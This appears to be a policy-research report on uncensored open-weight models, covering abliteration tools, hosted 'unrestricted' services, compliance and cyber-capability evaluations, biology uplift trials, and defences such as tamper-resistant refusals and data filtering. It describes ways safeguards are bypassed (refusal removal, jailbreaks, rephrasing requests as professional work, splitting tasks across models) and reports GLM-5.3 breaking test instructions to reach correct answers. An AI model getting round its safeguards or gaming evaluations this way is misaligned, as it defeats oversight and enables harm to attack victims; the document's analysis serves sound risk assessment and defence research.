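| NPR | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
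| Stokel-Walker | Models on Hugging Face with any of three labels | July 2026 | over 6,500 |
| NCITE | Abliterated models | September 2026 | over 5,000 |

These figures are poor measures of danger. A count of models gives ten repackaged copies of a small model for writing erotica ten times the weight of one uncensored version of a powerful model. Download counts are no better, because the same person may download a model many times and an automated program may do so thousands of times. If each of the 19 million downloads of Mistral's model had gone to a different person, and one person in a million belonged to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, about 19 of them would belong to it, and download counts could not identify them.

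What people do with a model after downloading it is even harder to observe. NCITE points out that not even the police can trace what people ask a model on their own computers. Researchers can see when somebody publishes a file, and occasionally when somebody boasts or gets caught. The growth from 600 models to 6,000 is good evidence that hobbyists find the tools useful and easy to use, but researchers can't use it to estimate the number of hazardous users, because it would look much the same with five as with five thousand.

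### Models for attackers

In computer security, some makers of these tools now cater directly to attackers. The argument about lone users rests on the assumption that hobbyists make the tools for other purposes and attackers merely take them. Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face whose uploaders advertise them for offensive cybersecurity, which means breaking into systems with or without permission. On one model's page, the uploader describes tests in which it produced working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. Hugging Face had removed a similar model in October 2026, but the same uploader still offered others under less explicit names.

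Much of this may be marketing rather than hazard-specific work. The page that describes tests is the most likely exception. If the makers did run them, they spent time finding out whether the model is useful for attacks, which a hobbyist who wants a model for fiction has no reason to do. Even this work may have legitimate customers, because penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own networks, would want the same information.

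Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw offering the models to everyone as different. The difference matters most for unskilled users, who might not otherwise have known which model to choose.

Specialised work is therefore now on offer in at least one field. This makes the first premise easier to accept, because a lone user can download some of that work along with the general-purpose kind. But it also suggests that attackers may want more than a model without refusals, and that someone interested in attacks still has to supply the rest. Anyone who relies on such a person's published work is free riding on something closer to a dedicated community than to a circle of novelists. Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues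 report a comparable offer for biological weapons, though neither set out to find one. Such an offer would also lack the many legitimate users that attack software has.

### Services that spare the user even the tool

A person can also pay to use an uncensored model on someone else's computers without installing anything. They can then use large models, which require hardware that few people have at home. Of the uncensored models on Hugging Face, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. The most capable open-weight models are many times larger.

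Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that is named after abliteration and promises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released the same month. The start-up advertises its version for offensive security work that other models refuse. A spokesperson told Wright that the start-up's models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company can evidently keep some limits, and has chosen not to set one for attacks on computers.

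In October the company added a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, and said it would keep no record of what users type or what the model replies, as Wright reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026). The launch came in a week when website owners around the world were rushing to fix newly disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use. Wright also reports that when the news site TechCrunch tested the company's AI, it agreed to write a program for stealing passwords from a browser and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The test shows that a paying customer can get the AI to accept such requests, but not that its answers were any good.

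Commercial services and hobbyists also supply one another. 10a Labs describes a company that sells access to 144 models, some from the big laboratories and some uncensored. The company commissioned one of the uncensored models from a hobbyist who had made popular ones before, and hobbyists then produced 73 repackaged copies of it. The company also offers a model that someone uncensored with Heretic. On GitHub, 77 projects use the company's service or its commissioned model, including at least one imitation of WormGPT. The survey also includes 110 free applications that let people chat with an uncensored model on the messaging app Telegram.

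Customers of such a service do not depend on a dedicated community unless the operator has also done hazard-specific work. But a hosted service, unlike a downloaded model, sends a hazardous user's requests through the operator's machines, and the customer usually leaves a payment record. If the operator promises not to keep the conversations, customers have to take that on trust. Somebody planning a serious crime must therefore choose between a smaller model that nobody can monitor and a larger one that somebody might, unless they can afford the hardware to run the larger one themselves.

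### Whether the supply depends on a few people

The evidence so far suggests that the supply of repackaged copies could withstand the loss of a major account, even though three accounts made more than half of them. One of the three, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models persist as further copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. The remaining thousand or so repackagers made about four copies each on average, so nobody could replace the largest accounts immediately. But the work is largely automatic, and a few volunteers with enough computing power could take over much of it.

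Heretic, a single program released by one developer, accounts for about half of the new originals. But its code is public, so people can keep using their copies and other programmers can adapt it without the original developer. Keeping it up to date is harder, because companies change the internal design of their models, and a program that works on one design may fail on the next until somebody updates it. A hobbyist who wants to use a new model has a reason to write that update and, as von Hippel's research suggests, little reason to keep it secret. If nobody wrote it, beginners would lose the most. About 640 makers had managed without Heretic before it existed, and anyone who can program could still use the brief retraining that Qi and colleagues demonstrated.

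The supply depends much more heavily on the companies that train the original models. By a rough calculation from the shares 10a Labs gives, about three quarters of the uncensored models and copies descend from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral's models. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored models at the start of 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and the share has since stayed at around half. Hobbyists seem to use whichever good models are available, so if one company stopped publishing models, they would probably switch to another's. If every company stopped, hobbyists would have no new models to uncensor, but anyone could still use and copy the old ones.

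## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

An uncensored model is useful to a user with hazardous aims only if it answers the hazardous request (premise 2) and the answer is good enough to act on (premise 3). Researchers know much more about premise 2. Anyone can check whether a model has replied, but only experts can judge whether the reply would help with a biological attack, and they can't safely publish their answer key.

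### How often uncensored models comply

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) collected the records of 8,608 models on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested weakened safeguards. Sokhansanj then tested 20 of these models on unsafe requests, including ones for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways around regulations. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%.

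An average of 80% probably understates what a determined person can get, because they can try several models, repeat a request that one of them declines, and keep whichever answers most readily. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", so the collection may contain models whose makers cared about fiction and changed the refusals only lightly.

Model size made little difference to compliance. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as models with 70 billion. This fits the evidence that refusal is a general behavior. Smaller models usually know less, so a high compliance rate doesn't show that a model is capable.

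Most of these requests involve harms much less serious than the ones that matter most here. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism of older sets of test requests, which mostly cover common crimes. They used a language model to write 1,111 new questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Their toolkit removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They ran it on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, which range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Dangerous capability, which they measured by combining a model's willingness to answer with its knowledge, grew substantially once the safeguards were gone. Nearly all of that growth must have come from willingness, because removing refusals adds almost nothing to what a model knows. Premise 2 therefore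 seems to hold for the most serious subjects as well as for fraud and propaganda.

### How researchers decide that a model has complied

The easiest way to measure compliance is to search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot help with that" and count every answer without one as compliant. But a model may apologise for the length of its answer and then give a complete one, which this method counts as a refusal. Or it may rephrase the question and discuss the history of the subject without ever answering, which the method counts as compliance. The method is especially unreliable for edited models, because the edit can suppress the familiar wording of a refusal without making the answer useful.

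Many researchers now have a second language model grade each answer according to a set of instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues used such a grader, whose grades agree well with people's judgements of how harmful an answer is. Graders can still give high marks to an answer that only sounds helpful, so some evaluators also measure how much information an answer contains.

In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a large open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026, two months before GLM-5.3. Graders decided whether each answer complied fully, and CAISI separately measured what share of the terms relevant to the request appeared in it. CAISI also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a refusal. The best jailbreak for malicious cyber requests tended to make the model's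 answers less detailed, so a person who uses a jailbreak may learn less from the model than its compliance suggests.

Counting relevant terms is also flawed, because an answer can contain all the right words and connect them wrongly. CAISI notes that its biology test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. Similarly, Sokhansanj's 80.0% is the share of requests the models complied with, whether or not the answers were correct.

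### Willing but wrong

Suppose a beginner asks a small uncensored model how to break into a company's network, and the model replies with ten numbered steps. The third step calls for a program that does not exist, and the sixth relies on a flaw that the company's software never had. A grader checking only for compliance would give this answer full marks. The beginner does not know enough to see the mistakes until the steps fail, and even then he may not be able to tell which one failed.

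Dombrowski and colleagues designed their method to keep willingness and knowledge apart. They measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security from an existing test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are generally harmless, but they cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so models rarely refuse them. In case a model did want to refuse, the researchers looked at which of the four answer letters it rated as most probable and counted that as its answer. They then multiplied the two results:

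effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

The safety gap is this figure for the model without safeguards minus the same figure for the original model.

In an invented example, a small model answers 30% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 20% of the dangerous requests. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 6%. If a tool raises its compliance to 95%, its score rises to about 28%. A large model that answers 75% correctly, with the same compliance rates before and after, goes from 15% to about 71%. The same change in compliance adds about 22 percentage points to the small model's score and 56 to the large model's.

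The real models followed this pattern, with the safety gap widening as model size increased. Together with Sokhansanj's result on size, this suggests that the tools make small and large models about equally likely to comply, but large models can provide more knowledge. A removal tool therefore becomes more dangerous as companies publish better models, even if nobody improves the tool.

The measure is crude, and Dombrowski and colleagues present it as a limited estimate. Random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a model that knew nothing and complied with 95% of requests would score about 24%. Most of the small model's 28% in the example could come from guessing. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the model knows as much about the dangerous requests it answers as about the harmless questions in the test. A direct test would need realistic dangerous requests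 and correct answers from experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test and warned that publishing one could be a serious security risk.

They also found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. A user with hazardous aims is likely to remove those safeguards, and testing only the original model doesn't account for that. A good score on such a test could mean that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or only that it has been trained to refuse.

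### What the edit costs the user

Removing refusals can damage a model, and serious damage would weaken premise 3. The evidence suggests that abilities mostly survive, as they did in the models that Arditi and colleagues edited. Dombrowski and colleagues found that abliteration harmed the quality of answers to ordinary questions less than retraining did. Sokhansanj, summarising earlier work, adds that a model that has lost some ability may still be useful.

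The effects on judgement are a bigger problem for a user without expertise. The abliterated models in the forecasting experiments used fewer hedging words. Those experiments did not include hazardous requests, so the models may not behave the same way when answering them. If they do, the beginner in the example would get a wrong answer with fewer warnings that it might be wrong. A skilled programmer would notice that the program in the third step doesn't exist and ask again. The side effects would therefore fall mainly on unskilled users, who also have the most to gain from an easy removal tool.

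A user can sometimes make up for the weakness of an uncensored model by using a second one. Sokhansanj describes a demonstration in which a team had an uncensored model write basic malware and then used a more capable model, with its safeguards intact, to refine it into ransomware. If the user can divide the work into a part that looks criminal and a part that looks ordinary, premises 2 and 3 do not have to hold for the same model, which makes the conditions of the argument about lone users somewhat easier to meet. But the user must know how to divide the work, and the company that runs the second model may notice.

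### How far open models trail in cyberattacks

The best evidence on premise 3 comes from computer security, because an evaluator can give a model a real flaw in a program and see whether the attack works. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones, whose weights their developers keep private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight models four to seven months behind. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

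The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted them into four difficulty levels, from tasks for a technically trained person with little security experience to those for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best closed models released four months earlier. A DeepSeek model matched a closed model released five months earlier.

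The higher figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One of them requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

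CAISI reached a similar conclusion from different tests. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier, but well below the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, soon outperformed GLM-5.2 in the joint tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. One of the models behind that jump was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders because it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) by itself. The next open-weight release came close to matching it within about four months.

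### GLM-5.3

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

Training a model by having it practise attacks looks like hazard-specific work, which a dedicated community might once have had to do. Z.ai did it because defenders also want a model that can find flaws, and spent more than any group of amateurs could have afforded. It then released the result for free. A lone user may therefore be able to rely on others for specialised training as well as for a removal tool.

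According to Z.ai's own figures, which Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real. That was slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai reported for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. GLM-5.3 was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks. In two hours it completed 105 attack-development tasks, against 181 for Mythos 5, and in six hours it completed 130, against 247. The extra four hours added 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5.

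Z.ai and CAISI have both used a test of this second ability called ExploitBench. It contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model's score is the share of steps towards full control that it achieves across all the flaws, so it can score points without completing any attack.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
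| GLM-5.2 | open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 54.4% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |
| Claude Mythos 5 | closed | 78.0% | Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen |

CAISI used its own version of the test, so its figures are not strictly comparable with Z.ai's. But the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is too large to come only from the difference in method. Japan's AI Safety Institute independently found the newer model more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

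Anthropic published its own tests in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance. An attacker can make up for a success rate of about one in eight by running the model many times, and failed attempts use only computing time.

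Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and customers who worry about GLM-5.3's safeguards may prefer Anthropic's products. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied that by early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But a company that wanted only to promote its own model would be unlikely to report that a free rival had nearly caught up with it. Other assessments also support the main finding. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the Japanese tests also showed that it was a large advance.

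The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier evaluation in which GLM-5.2 also did best on short, bounded tasks. Across all these evaluations, open-weight models were much better at individual parts of an attack than at complete attacks. A lone user who can plan an attack and link the parts together therefore gains more from these models than one who needs the model to do everything.

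### How far the cyber scores can be trusted

Some features of the tests make the models look more dangerous than they are. ExploitBench gives the model both the flawed program and its fix, which points to the flaw. This resembles an attack on people who have not yet installed an update, but not the search for an unknown flaw. AISI's simulated networks have deliberately placed vulnerabilities, no defenders watching for intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain.

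Scores can also overstate a model's skill by including correct answers reached by cheating. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some of Irregular's tests. An attacker doesn't object to rule-breaking in itself and may even welcome a model that looks for shortcuts. But he also needs the model to follow his own instructions, such as to avoid a machine that would raise the alarm, and a model that ignores its testers may ignore him too.

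Other features of the tests make the models look less dangerous. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate their ability. The tests of long attacks mostly measure a model working alone, whereas a person can correct it when it stalls. If GLM-5.2 stopped after step 11 because it had lost track of the plan, a moderately skilled user might get it going again with one sentence, but if step 12 was too hard for it, the user would have to supply the missing skill.

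The largest uncertainty in the argument about lone users is that most of these tests used unmodified models. CAISI says it tested no version with its refusals removed. Sokhansanj tested modified models, but only for compliance, and the examples given for size have 14 and 70 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion. The claim that an uncensored version of the strongest open-weight model would comply with hazardous requests and be able to carry them out therefore combines compliance tests of smaller models with ability tests of unmodified ones. The claim is probably true, since abliteration has done little damage to general abilities wherever researchers have measured it. But long attacks require hundreds of successive decisions, and a slight loss of judgement that doesn't show up in a multiple-choice test could matter more there.

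CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, so a lone user who wants the abilities in these evaluations must rent hardware or pay for a hosted service. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models. For a person with modest savings, the risk of leaving records is probably a greater obstacle than the price.

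### Biology is harder to test

Researchers test knowledge, willingness or harmless laboratory work, because they can't let someone attempt a biological attack to see whether a model would help. Each of these tests covers only part of the ability that premise 3 requires.

On a test of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 answered 91.4% correctly, while three leading closed models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. This gap is much smaller than the one in exploit-building. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, although less often than other Chinese models. These results don't show that the detailed answers were correct or that a reader could have used them. A model can also do well on general science without having hazardous knowledge, since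 its developer may have left the most dangerous material out of the training data.

Before releasing GPT-OSS, OpenAI tried to find out how capable the model could be made in biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) describes how the researchers removed its refusals, then trained it further on tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges. This version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. The modified model may have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open-weight models.

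The study went much further than a removal tool does. Specialists who knew the model and had a leading company's computers gave it additional training specific to the hazard, so a lone user with Heretic would almost certainly have obtained less from GPT-OSS. The finding was good evidence against premise 3 in biology for that model at that time, but it is weak evidence about open-weight models released a year later. OpenAI also had an interest in concluding that its model was safe to publish.

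Trials with novices come closer to measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without relevant expertise worked on difficult computer-based biology problems, either with language models or with only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers from the models or when to trust them.

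Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting standard laboratory tasks chosen to resemble parts of the work of producing a virus. One group could use leading language models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would be a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times.

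So few people in either group finished the whole sequence that the trial could not have detected a modest difference in completion rates, and both groups might do better with the models of late 2026. Still, the two trials together suggest that a model that quadruples a novice's score on written problems may do little for a similar person at a laboratory bench, where success also depends on manual technique and on noticing that something has gone wrong. A high score on a knowledge test such as the one Dombrowski and colleagues used should therefore count as weaker evidence of danger in biology than a high score on exploit-building does in computer security.

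Mistakes are also easier to find and correct in software than in laboratory work. Code either runs or fails, often within seconds, and the model can read the error message and try again. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may come to light only after days, or not at all, and a novice must notice that something is wrong before they can tell the model. An uncensored model that is wrong half the time could therefore still be quite useful to an attacker who works with software, but would be much less useful to a beginner in a laboratory.

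### Models that hardly refuse to begin with

For some of the most capable open-weight models, refusals were barely an obstacle even before anyone removed them. AISI says safeguards largely did not interfere with its tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a short task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations when UK AISI and CAISI evaluated it. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Removal tools seem to add very little if an attacker can already get help from the original model.

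The objection is strong for cyberattacks, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show that its strength depends on how the user phrases the request. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. CAISI then gave the model ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it never refused to continue. Both results make sense for a developer that wants to serve security professionals, who build exploits every day but seldom state a malicious purpose. An attacker who knows how professionals phrase their work can imitate them. A beginner who types what he wants is more likely to be refused, and a removal tool would spare him from learning to rephrase his request.

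Refusal-removal tools may matter more in biology. Fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask about the most dangerous procedures, so a developer can refuse such questions without losing many customers. The questions are also harder to disguise as ordinary work. GLM-5.2 still declined some of CAISI's sensitive biological questions, and an edited version would probably decline fewer.

Where the original model already complies, the removal tools deserve less of the blame for any harm that follows. By the marginal-risk standard that Kapoor and colleagues proposed, most of the blame would belong to the developer that published a capable model with weak safeguards. But premise 2 matters to the argument only because the user needs a model that answers, whether a hobbyist removed its refusals or the company never trained them in thoroughly. A lone attacker who can get exploits from the original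 GLM-5.3 has no more need of a dedicated community than one who uses an abliterated copy, and could still get those exploits if every removal tool disappeared.

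## Models built to withstand refusal removal

Developers who publish a model's weights can still try to limit how much an uncensored copy helps a hazardous user. They can train the model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it so that removing the refusals gains the user little. Hardened refusals frustrate everyone who wants an uncensored model, including novelists, so many harmless people have a reason to work on removing them, and a hazardous user can then exploit that work. Most hobbyists would never notice that a model lacked knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so they have less reason to restore it.

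### Making refusals harder to remove

Refusals are easy to remove because they depend on a small part of what happens inside a model. Researchers have tried to make refusal depend on more of the model, so that a small edit doesn't disable it completely. They have also simulated tampering during training to teach the model to keep refusing after someone alters it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models and found that refusal removal had not become uniformly harder.

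Even if a developer makes refusal removal take ten times as long, only the first person to uncensor the model has to spend that time. Everyone else can download that person's model or an updated version of the tool. In the invented example with ten hazardous users, the 400 hobbyists would spend the extra hours, and the ten would still spend five hours each. Hardened refusals therefore have to withstand the most skilled and persistent hobbyist, not just the average one, for as long as the model is worth using.

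Models built to withstand refusal removal can still give defenders time. If hobbyists need three months instead of three days to uncensor a model that is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use those months to fix the flaws it finds. The delay helps much less when the original model rarely refuses such work, as with GLM-5.3.

A developer could also give fewer people a reason to remove a model's refusals. If the model wrote the kidnapper's phone call for the novelist, she would not need a removal tool. But people like Weidmann, who object to a company deciding what a model may say, would still remove refusals, and one of them with enough skill could supply everyone else.

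### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. The hard part is finding the hazardous documents among hundreds of millions of others without throwing away much useful science.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to screen training data for knowledge related to biological threats. They started with about 24,000 scientific documents that other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and used a language model to extract a list of telltale terms from them. A simple program then searched the training data and kept every document that contained fewer than two of the terms. About 92% of the documents passed this step, which took very little computation.

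The rest could go to a second check, a small language model that the researchers had trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to distinguish the stand-in material from general biology and other text. The model scored each remaining document, and the researchers left out those above a threshold. For example, a recipe that mentions one kind of bacteria would pass the word search. A hospital's guide to infection control might contain several of the terms, but the second check would ideally keep it.

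O'Brien and colleagues used the filter in two ways. The stricter version skipped the second check and discarded every document that failed the word search, which was between 8 and 9% of them. The more lenient version applied the second check in the last phase of training, where it removed about 5% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents, repeating some so that the filtered models were trained on as much text as an unfiltered model they had trained for comparison.

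### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the test that Dombrowski and colleagues used. Test-takers can guess many of the answers, and always choosing the longest option gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and rewrote the test so that the model could not compare the options. On this harder form, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, although standard tests might miss some side effects of removing so much text.

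The team then tried to teach the models what the filter had left out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the missing knowledge, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that harmless retraining weakens refusals. A hobbyist who adapts a filtered model for fiction may therefore weaken its refusals by accident, but is unlikely to teach it about pathogens in the process.

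The protection from filtering largely disappears when someone supplies the missing text at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. A filtered model answered well when given the relevant summary, because filtering had removed facts from its memory but not its ability to understand text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands, and the extra computing costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would now cost less than $100 in computing. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, it would still be only thousands of dollars for a model a hundred times larger.

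That estimate is for someone who already has suitable training text and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. Their stand-in documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, so they think a good collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how good a collection must be to work.

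### What filtering can and cannot remove

Researchers who study filtering training data often use medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models can learn enough medicine for a loss of knowledge to show. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) left out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Models can learn from fragments, as when an early OpenAI model picked up some French from the occasional French phrase in English web pages. Rathi and Radford's largest model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they left out whole documents, the filtered model matched one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Both methods worked better in larger models, which is encouraging for developers whose models are hundreds of times bigger.

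In their tests, the filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. This counts against the worry that, if the two defences are combined, a model might know too little about a subject to recognise a question it should refuse.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. At regular intervals during the initial training, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed roughly 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, after filtering alone, and about 2.1 million after both filtering and suppression. Performance on other subjects fell slightly, most noticeably in biology.

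One novel is far less text than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model may learn a subject's vocabulary and style well before its facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a much larger model could answer questions. The comparison still suggests that a filter's durability depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

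Filtering seems to work better for some kinds of material than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that leaving out an entire field of science protects a model more durably than leaving out a niche topic or a tendency such as toxic language. They also mention that a filter had little effect in the GPT-OSS study, so the details of the method matter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular knowledge. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusals, because a filtered model may still answer a poisoner's questions, though with less information about poisons.

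The least encouraging results come from specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins and hardly affected their predictions of others. But further training on the missing sequences restored performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. A shortage of data protects language models, but it gives little protection here because most of the relevant sequences are public. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins in general, which is far from the ability to cause an outbreak.

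### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro kept so much of its hacking ability

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial open-weight model with about three trillion parameters, and said it had filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training while keeping general coding. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

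Moonshot tested the effect of filtering by having models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering therefore removed 9.5 percentage points of a 57.2-point gain, about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that matters little to an attacker who can try several targets.

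An outside test in December found that the filtered model kept a great deal of ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

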